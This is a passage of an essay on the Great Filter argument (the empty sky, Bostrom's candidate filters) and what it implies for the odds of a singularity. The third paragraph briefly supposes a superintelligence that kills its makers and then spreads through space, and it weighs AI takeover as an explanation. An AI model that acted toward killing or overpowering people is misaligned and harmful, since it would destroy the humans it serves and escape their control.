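The other indirect argument starts from the empty sky:

1. Astronomers have found no sign of alien civilisations.
2. If many Earth-like planets produced civilisations that spread through space, some would probably be visible.
3. So at least one step between an Earth-like planet and a visible civilisation must be extremely improbable. This step is the Great Filter.
4. If we have not already passed it, it lies ahead of us, and nearly every civilisation at our stage fails.

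We may well have already passed the Great Filter. Bostrom's candidates for it include the first self-copying molecules, the first complex cells and sexual reproduction. Intelligence also arrived late on Earth, which Carter took as a sign of improbable steps in our past. Bostrom concludes that we cannot learn much from the argument at present. If scientists found life that had evolved independently on another planet, the early steps would look easier, and the filter would more likely be ahead of us. Fossils of complex organisms would be especially strong evidence of this.

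A filter ahead of us would count against a singularity more directly than the Doomsday argument does. A superintelligence that killed its makers could still spread through space, so collapse or extinction before superintelligence would explain an empty sky better than AI takeovers would. But superintelligences might not spread, or might spread in ways that telescopes can't detect, in which case an empty sky would not be evidence for or against singularities.

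Someone who thinks there is a 10% chance of a nearly impassable filter between today and superintelligence should put the chance of ever reaching a singularity no higher than about 90%. Because so many candidates for the filter are in our past, subtracting a few percentage points seems more reasonable. The argument gives no reason to change the expected date of a singularity if civilisation gets past any such filter.
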